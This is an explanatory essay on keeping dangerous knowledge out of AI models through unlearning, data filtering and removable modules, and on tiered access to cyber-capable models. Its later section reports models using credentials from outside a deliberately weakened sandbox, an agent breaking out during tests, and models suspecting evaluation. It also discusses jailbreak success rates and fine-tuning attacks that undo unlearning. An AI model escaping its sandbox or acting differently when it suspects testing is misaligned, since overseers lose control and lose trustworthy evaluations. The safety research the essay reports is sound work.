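To make a model unlearn something, a developer collects a *forget set* of dangerous text and a *retain set* of text the model should still handle well. The simplest method runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting that text, and trains as usual on the retain set. Other methods train the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal signals or makes it treat every possible next word as equally likely.

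In 2024 researchers released WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, along with an unlearning method that uses scrambling. The questions cover fairly harmless background knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Many groups have since used the questions to measure forgetting, and several methods have lowered models' scores.

Most of this forgetting turned out to be shallow. *Fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text, can reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 examples, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). One explanation is that the light retraining used for unlearning changes the model's behaviour only superficially and leaves the old knowledge in place.

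Unlearning also tends to damage harmless knowledge of the same subject. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) collected 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and social engineering. Each pair contained one harmful and one harmless use of the same concept. They trained four models on both halves, then tried four methods of making them forget the harmful half. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the original text. In the smallest model, the simplest method cut the score on harmful questions from 0.68 to 0.12, but it cut the score on harmless ones from 0.70 to 0.09. A good answer in different words would also score low, so the measure may exaggerate the damage. But all four methods separated the two uses poorly, and the results depended more on the concept and the model than on the method.

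A preprint from October 2026 claims to do better. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, argues that harmful and harmless science are hard to pull apart because they share vocabulary, and because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so that many concepts share the same weights. His method first runs harmless questions about the subject through the model and records which directions its internal signals take. If the columns of a matrix V are those directions (at right angles to each other and of length one), he multiplies every change to the weights by

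P = I − VVᵀ.

The change cannot affect any signal h that lies entirely in the harmless directions, because Ph = 0. In one model, the change cut the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered all the matching harmless questions correctly. In another, the rate fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%.

Ronchetti also tested how long the forgetting lasts. Ordinary unlearning lost half its effect within 30 steps of fine-tuning, while his method held for all 100 steps he tried. This is encouraging, but 100 steps is a short attack, and he used models with only three or four billion weights.

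### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes dangerous text before the model trains on it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then read each remaining document and reject it if it looked dangerous enough. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

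O'Brien and colleagues compared a weak and a strong version of the filter. In the main stage of training, both dropped every document with two or more listed terms, 8.4% of the total. In the shorter final stage, the strong version applied the same rule, while the weak version used the classifier and so removed about half as much. They also trained an unfiltered model for comparison. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones did not get less training.

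O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these right, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers prepared two harder versions. One dropped every question that three other models could guess from the answer options alone. The other scored each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options. On the first version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a strong unlearning method that scrambles internal signals. On the second, the filtered models did no better than chance.

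Filtering's main advantage was durability. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models that relied on safeguards added after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

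O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost would deter an individual much more than a government or a wealthy group. The attack's 305 million tokens are also less than 0.06% of the models' training data, so the study provides little evidence of how well the models would resist an attacker with much more data.

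The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology, but the tests of general knowledge left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap with what the filter is meant to remove. A filtered model could therefore have lost harmless virology along with the dangerous kind and still passed. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to settle which biology is dangerous, and took the WMDP questions as their target. A company that wanted to use a filter would have to decide which biology is dangerous before training, and changing that decision later would be expensive.

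Several large companies had by then said that they filter harmful content out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained exactly what it removed or how it measured success.

### Routing knowledge into removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A vaccine laboratory may need virology knowledge that the public should not have, and a company that wanted to serve both would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a possible way around this, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, which did the research with Anthropic.

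A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of artificial neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds several much smaller blocks, or modules, beside it, one for each sensitive subject. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, the block's output for an input x is

output = core(x) + m₁·virology(x) + m₂·cyber(x) + m₃·nuclear(x) + m₄·Lisp(x),

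where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

After each batch of text, training changes the weights by following the *gradient*. It normally changes all of them, but GRAM changes only some, depending on the batch's label.

- *A batch of virology papers.* The core and the virology module make the predictions together. The virology module always learns from the batch, while the core learns from only some of these batches, which the program picks at random.
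- *A batch of general text.* The core always learns. On some of these batches, a randomly chosen module also switches on and learns, so that the core gets used to working both with and without modules.

After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which should remove most of what the model learned only from virology papers. A trusted laboratory could use the same model with the module still in place.

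Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the core as frozen whenever the model reads sensitive text. In the main test, however, the core still learned from about half of the batches of sensitive text. These batches can teach the core useful general lessons, but whatever it learns from them remains after the developer deletes the module.

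### The compute ratio

To measure how much a model has lost, Roland and colleagues start from its *loss*, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token. Losses are hard to compare directly, because each further reduction takes more training than the last. They therefore convert loss into training time. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data and record its loss on each subject as it learns. Another model's *compute ratio* for a subject is

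compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss ÷ training in its whole run.

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 2.14 after 5,000 steps and 2.00 at the end. If another model has a loss of 2.14 with its virology module deleted, its compute ratio for virology is 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5. Its loss is only 7% higher than the ordinary model's final loss, but it does no better on virology than the ordinary model did halfway through training. A ratio of 1 means that it does as well as the fully trained ordinary model.

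However, a model with a ratio of 0.5 still knows a lot about virology. It predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training, and a very large model has learned a great deal by that point.

### What Roland and colleagues found

Roland and colleagues started with a very small model and two million computer-written children's stories, labelled by topic (48 in all). They made four of the topics removable. One story begins with a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring sound. The model had him find a small glowing alien when the module for alien stories was on, and see tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

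The table gives average compute ratios for this test. LoRA here means training the model on the general stories alone and then adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method. The last column gives the ratios for the removed topics after an attacker fine-tuned the model on 128 short passages from each.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after the attack |
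|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering, while MaxEnt's forgetting almost disappeared under attack. But even filtering caused only mild forgetting. A model never trained on stories labelled with a given topic still reached 0.78 on that topic, presumably because children's stories use much the same language whatever they are about.

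The experiments with stories also varied how often the core learned from the removable topics. When the core never did, the removed topics scored 0.69 and the general stories 0.90. When it always did, they scored 0.89 and 0.97. A developer therefore has to give up some general ability to get cleaner removal. Removal also became somewhat weaker as the number of removable topics rose from 4 to 20, and a company might well want to remove more than four.

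The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights. Each read about 16 billion tokens of general text, made up of educational web pages, ordinary computer code and scientific papers. Roland and colleagues added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects, or 0.25% of the total apiece:

- virology, from papers in a biomedical archive;
- cybersecurity, from research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems;
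- nuclear physics, from papers and a US Department of Energy archive;
- Lisp code, which stood in for a specialised or private body of code.

The general text included scientific papers in the same format, so that a model would not do badly on virology just because the format was unfamiliar.

Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the model, one with none of the four subjects and four with a single subject each. GRAM and LoRA roughly matched filtering on general text, the subjects they kept and the subjects they removed. With the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio for that subject was about 0.98. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each removed subject mostly undid MaxEnt's removal, but GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their larger models with about 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues expect that a much bigger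 attack would partly restore the removed knowledge in their own models too, including the filtered ones.

Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions, while GRAM needed one. The saving grows with the number of versions. Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate run for each. A company that wanted only a public version and a full version would save only one training run, since filtering would need two.

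LoRA needed no more compute than GRAM and did about as well in the main comparison, so the case for choosing GRAM over LoRA depends on two further tests. In the first, Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules at once, which they had never done in training. GRAM's virology score held steady, while LoRA's scores fell in every subject.

In the second, they removed the labels from half the training data, because real labels are always incomplete. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, so their models learned the sensitive subjects from it, and the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM switched on all its modules for unlabelled text, and its ratio was 0.60. Its modules seem to attract text similar to what they already specialise in, though this explanation is unconfirmed. The labels were missing at random, and Roland and colleagues say further work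 should look at non-random labelling errors, which seem more likely in practice. For example, a filter that relies on English keywords might miss most dangerous text in other languages.

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more data for the larger ones. They kept virology in these models and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. The larger models recovered less under attack. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns how language works, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger one learns more facts that appear only in specialised text.

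This trend matters because a method that worked only on tiny models would be useless to the companies that worry people most. But the results for the two largest sizes come from a single run each. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion weights also didn't fit the trend, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they trained that model. The attack stayed the same size while the models' training data grew a hundredfold, which probably explains part of the greater resistance. The compute ratio is also relative, and Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A ratio of 0.5 on a far larger model could leave more dangerous knowledge in place than a ratio of 1 on one of the models they tested.

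Nobody has tried GRAM at the scale of the leading models, and it isn't known whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and says it may never do so.

### Information that comes back

A model without dangerous knowledge can still use such knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. Someone with no training could answer them easily with the summary but would struggle without it. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped by stopping the models from using such passages. An attacker who fine-tuned a model and also gave it the summary beat every defence the researchers tried.

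O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases the model adds little, because a person who can search for the document can also read it. This is a good reply when the answer is one fact in one paper, but it is less convincing for an agent that can read several hundred papers, notice which results conflict and work out a procedure that none of them gives in full. A strong enough reasoner might also work out some of the missing facts from general biology. The models in these studies were too weak to do either, so we cannot tell from the experiments how much filtering would achieve in a leading model with a web browser.

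The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could filter dual-use material out of the model and put it in a database that only vetted customers can search, so access would depend on who the user is rather than on what the model learned in training.

### Facts and skills

When two other groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues retested one group's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, because a model needs no special facts to behave in those ways.

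They did not test skills such as finding flaws in software. But their explanation suggests that many skills would be hard to remove, because a model can learn them from a lot of ordinary text. One WMDP question asks which mutations repeatedly appeared when the H5N1 flu virus became able to spread through the air between mammals. The answer is in a few papers, and a model that hasn't read them is unlikely to learn it from novels or computer programs. By contrast, noticing that a server copies in a message without checking its length takes an understanding of how programs use memory, which a model can learn from programming textbooks and millions of harmless programs. Nearly all of that text would remain if a developer removed every paper on computer security.

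Bengio, Clare and colleagues make a similar point about the limits of filtering. Their example is the overlap between commercially valuable coding skills and the skills used in cyberattacks.

The GRAM results are weaker evidence against this contrast than they first appear. The cybersecurity module could be removed about as cleanly as the others, but it had learned from research papers. Removing it made the model worse at predicting the text of security papers, and the general data still held about 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, 60 times as much as the cybersecurity papers. Roland and colleagues marked the words that became harder to predict in a sample sentence from each subject. The cybersecurity sentence defines a statistic from research on fooling classifiers, and the affected words included "attack" and "misclassify". A model could easily become worse at predicting such sentences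 and still be able to find the missing length check.

The Lisp module is a somewhat better test, because writing Lisp is a practical skill as well as a body of facts. Deleting the module removed much of the model's ability to predict Lisp code, even though the model was also trained on plenty of code in other languages. So at least some practical ability can be confined to a module. But much of what distinguishes Lisp from other languages is vocabulary and convention, which are more like facts than like the general ability to reason about what a program does. Next-token loss also does not show whether the model could still have written a working Lisp program after seeing a few examples. Roland and colleagues note that loss generally predicts performance on real tasks well, but agree that it may give an incomplete picture.

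Ronchetti's results also fit the contrast, though only weakly. The version of his method that edits the weights directly, without further training, cut one model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 41.1% to 39.1% and another's from 38.4% to 31.5%, where random guessing would score 25%. The small drops could mean that security knowledge is especially hard to remove, but they could equally be due to a weak method, or to small models that had little of it to begin with.

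The evidence is therefore stronger on virology than on software. Two careful studies of virology agree that developers can keep a good deal of specialist knowledge out of a model, or confine it to a removable part, with little measured loss of general ability. But these studies measured recall of facts and prediction of text, and someone making a pathogen would also need help when laboratory work goes wrong, which may require more general reasoning. The claim that hacking skill can't be removed rests mainly on an argument about where the skill comes from. A direct test would train a capable model with vulnerability reports and exploit code routed into a module, delete the module, and then check whether the model could still find and exploit flaws in programs it had never seen.

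## The view that the line belongs between users, not models

If developers cannot take hacking skill out of a capable model, they can still decide who gets to use it. This is the closest AI counterpart to germline law, which lets laboratories keep the gene-editing tool but forbids certain uses of it. Under *tiered access*, a developer gives different users access to different abilities of the same model or closely related ones. For example, a model might write a working attack on a bank's server for the bank's own security team but refuse the same request from a stranger. The approach sets no limit on how capable models become, which is probably much of its appeal to developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all adopted some version of it in 2026.

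### How a developer separates its users

Tiered access depends on the developer keeping the model's weights private. Customers send requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can put a barrier in either of two places.

A developer can place a *classifier*, a separate AI system that checks for signs of misuse, between the customer and the model. If the classifier flags a request, the developer can block it or pass it to a weaker model. Because the classifier is outside the model, the developer can switch it off for chosen accounts. The developer can also train the model itself to refuse, but those refusals are part of the model's weights, so customers who need such requests answered need a differently trained model.

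In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports how often its models responded to requests for advanced cyber work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them. The same model responded to 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, a tier for approved defenders in which OpenAI removed the filters outside the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version specially trained for a tier called Daybreak Red, responded to 95.0%. On these requests, then, nearly all the restraint came from the model's own training. The test covers only advanced requests, so Daybreak Blue probably helps more with everyday defence than the half-point difference suggests.

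### Mythos, Fable and Astra

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to sell it to the public. It offered the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 further organisations. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it was holding the model back to give the software industry time to prepare, because such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely (quoted in Willison, 2026).

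Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity and that it was adding about 150 organisations. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards it needed. On 9 June it announced that its safeguards were ready for a general release. It had been working on them for months, so the change may be less abrupt than it looks. Nobody outside the company had to agree that the safeguards were good enough.

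In June, Anthropic released one model under two names. It sold Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so a vetted virologist would not also get cyber access.

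Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too broad. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 handed over most requests about biology and chemistry. One reason was a test in which Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This ability could help gene therapists, who use such viruses to deliver treatments, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The classifiers still intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

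Governments can also change which users have access. After the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models. It restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations once the US government had approved, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* calls the lifting of export controls.

OpenAI drew a similar line in September when it released GPT-6 Astra. The public version reviews code and writes repairs but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be used in an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI limited exploit creation to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak. It restricted exploit creation because Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

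### Wider access since October

Since then the companies have given more people vetted access. On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level with three, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Who may apply | Examples of what it opens | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking that a flaw is real | No default limit |
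| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-ins, exploit development | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

An individual applying for the Defense level shows a government identity document and describes the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The higher levels have more requirements. For example, an in-house team that wants Red Team access must confirm that somebody with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic lists Mythos models at every level, although in its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it invites only organisations to apply for them. In April about 50 organisations had a Mythos-class model. By October, individuals could also apply for one, if the programme's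 terms are right.

Anthropic also lets some customers benefit from the ability without controlling it. A security firm can apply to run the model on a client's behalf, as long as the client sees only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Similarly, a hospital patient can receive edited cells without handling the gene editor.

OpenAI followed on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit flaws. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that a select group of Daybreak Red customers got it first and that OpenAI planned to extend it to all Daybreak Red customers within weeks. OpenAI also let more organisations and individual researchers test Astra through Daybreak Blue. Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

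Four days later Anthropic released new versions of its pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop in blocks is consistent with that claim, but it would also occur if the classifiers were missing more attacks. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing the rate of missed attacks.

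During training, Anthropic limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. These limits applied to vetted and unvetted customers alike. Checking users could not have served the same purpose, because in this case Anthropic was concerned about the ability itself.

### Purposes instead of substances

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 regulates a general technology by what people do with it. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless somebody intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*. The treaty does not rely on a list of banned poisons because many poisons have ordinary uses and chemists can always invent new ones. Water companies may buy chlorine by the tonne, but an army that fires chlorine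 at people breaks the treaty. The 2018 Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury was unlawful even though the treaty's lists of chemicals for special monitoring did not name that family of nerve agents until later.

Anthropic's rules have a similar structure. The *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data at every level, however well Anthropic has vetted the customer. A user's identity is imperfect evidence of their purpose, because a vetted tester may be planning a theft and a student with no credentials may just be curious.

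The treaty also requires that the types and quantities of a chemical be consistent with the permitted purpose, so a declared intention is not enough. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be converted into mustard gas in one step. An ink factory doesn't need to explain a small stock, but a company that sells no ink would need to explain several hundred tonnes. International inspectors can visit and check the quantities.

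Quantity helps much less with AI because an attacker may need only one forbidden answer, such as a working exploit. That makes the first of the three tests, whether people can recognise the dangerous part in time, harder to pass. A tester and a thief can send the same request, and a classifier usually cannot determine whether the target's owner has given permission. The Red Team rule about advance approval at least puts the burden on the customer, though Anthropic asks only for confirmation.

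Developers look instead for suspicious patterns across many requests. Anthropic keeps Mythos and Fable traffic for 30 days by default so that its monitors can do this. Such monitoring is the closest equivalent to inspectors counting barrels of chemicals, and it could expose a customer who claims to defend one company while probing fifty others. But the company doing the inspecting is also the seller. It may withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion, and it loses revenue when it does. The chemical treaty requires member states to criminalize the banned acts and accept outside inspections. A government could impose similar duties on AI companies, and the role of US officials in Anthropic's highest level is a small step in that direction.

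### How far the forbidden side is

The third test is how hard it is to move from the permitted side to the forbidden one. For a vetted customer, it is very easy. A tester who can break into an employer's server can point the same agent at somebody else's, much as an embryologist with an edited embryo needs only a willing patient to cross the line. The barriers are the same kind as in germline law, since the tester has given a name, the developer has a record, and the act is a crime.

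An outsider has to find a way in. The most obvious is a jailbreak. More than 1,000 hours of outside attempts, for which Anthropic offered rewards, turned up no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a single method that works on many forbidden requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. OpenAI's jailbreak tests found that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. If an attacker got through 8.5% of the time and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

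1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, and the test used many different requests, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much a small failure rate can matter. Anthropic replies that safeguards don't need to be perfect. It concedes that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use one at scale. That is a reasonable goal against criminals who need to attack thousands of targets, but it is less reassuring when someone needs only one good answer about a virus.

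An outsider could also use a vetted customer's account. To guard against this, Anthropic makes customers replace their access keys at least every seven days, and OpenAI has required physical security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. These measures protect against a stolen password but do little about a dishonest employee.

A thief could go after the weights instead. The unrestricted model has to exist inside the company, whatever the company sells. In August OpenAI listed stronger protection and encryption of weights among its precautions for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Theft could be called an objection to building the model at all, since a developer that sold it to nobody would have the same file to guard. I think that reply is right, but it concedes that a line between users fails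 once the weights get out. Germline law doesn't have this weakness, because it still works even though the laboratory methods are published.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, without access to its weights. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that illicit distillation happens at industrial scale and can reproduce abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic has reported that its current techniques cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. A determined copier could try to compensate by using ten to a hundred times as many accounts, which is a real obstacle, though perhaps not for a government.

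### Waiting for open weights

Someone denied access to a closed model may only need to wait for an open-weight model to match it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If the institute's range holds for Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, a downloadable equivalent would appear between August and early November 2026. The trend is a weak guide to any particular model, so the real date could be later. Still, a lag of this size means that tiered access delays the spread of an ability by months, after which anyone can run an equivalent model without a classifier or an identity check.

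Supporters can accept this, since a delay was Anthropic's stated aim. The delay's value depends on what defenders get done in the meantime. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs many servers, and 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that developers have patched everything OpenAI found, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* mentions 304 critical findings disclosed with proposed patches and notes that independent verification is limited. According to The Vanguard USA, the search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws. Once a comparable model is open, attackers could search at similar prices for flaws that defenders missed or whose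 patches they have not yet installed.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that the head start goes to the wrong people. He argues that large companies can afford the contracts, while the volunteers who maintain much of the code those companies depend on will face the same attacks later. He is partly out of date about who can apply, since both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes accept individuals, and Anthropic names open-source maintainers among them. But some researchers similarly complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave defenders worse off than attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's August figures for advanced requests lend their complaint some support.

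A head start helps less in biology than in software. A software company can fix a flaw and send out the correction within days. Vaccines and better surveillance would help against a new virus, but they take longer than the few months that the lag provides. So the case for tiered access as a delay is fairly good for software but does not carry over to biology, the other main field in which developers use it.

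A government could lengthen the delay by forbidding developers to publish the weights of models above some level of ability. It would need a way to decide which models qualify, and other countries would have to agree. So a lasting line between users seems to require a line between models too.

### Harm without a malicious user

Rules about users assume that the danger comes from what a person intends, but a model can also do harm while trying to carry out a legitimate request. Anthropic tested this in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic designed the scenarios to elicit this behavior, so these are not rates for ordinary work. Still, Anthropic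 had reserved Mythos 5 for its most trusted customers, and vetting them did not change how the model behaved.

Tiered access may even make this problem worse, because trusted customers get a model with fewer filters. OpenAI acknowledges in its August announcement that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises Daybreak customers to isolate their agents and have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before they run. Vetting customers also cannot stop an agent from breaking out during the developer's own tests, as happened at OpenAI in July.

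The developers' answer is to train models that stay within the limits they are given. In graded runs without its usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds 0.07% of the time, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to International Business Times. That is a large improvement on the company's own test, but at that rate about seven in every 10,000 such runs would still go out of bounds. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour outside the tests harder to predict.

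## Whether dangerous abilities rise together with useful ones

Vetting customers restricts who can use a dangerous ability, while limits on compute, autonomy and training data apply to the models themselves. How much useful ability people would lose to any of these limits depends largely on how AI systems improve. If a model that gets better at ordinary work automatically gets better at hacking or at helping someone make a virus, people can avoid the dangerous ability only by giving up much of the useful one. If a dangerous ability can lag behind or outpace general ability, developers may be able to hold it back and keep most of the rest.

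People who say that dangerous and useful abilities "rise together" may mean that, across many models, those with high scores on ordinary tests also score high on tests of dangerous skill. Or they may mean that training one model on harmless tasks also gives it a dangerous skill. Either claim could be true and a developer might still be able to remove the skill. More comfortable cars tend to have higher top speeds, because expensive cars tend to have both, but a manufacturer can fit a speed limiter to a comfortable car.

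### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of its tests, attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and states that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." It reports that the same improvements made the model much better at repairing flaws. Anthropic's description of Project Glasswing explains that a model that can deeply understand and modify complex software can also find the software's weak points.

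The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, start the model as an agent, and give it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to check. Many copies work at once, each on a different file. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash the machine over a network. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training have asked the model to work overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. Previously unknown flaws are useful evidence because a model that produces a published exploit may only be reproducing it from its training data.

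Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got past the second level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, which is full control of the program, on ten targets.

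Anthropic notes in Mythos Preview's system card, a report of the model's test results, that nearly every success in the Firefox test used the same two flaws and that the test left out the browser's sandbox. With those two flaws removed, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, so outside results are better evidence of whether the ability is real. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated company network that takes 32 linked steps to take over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also succeeded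 73% of the time on separate expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

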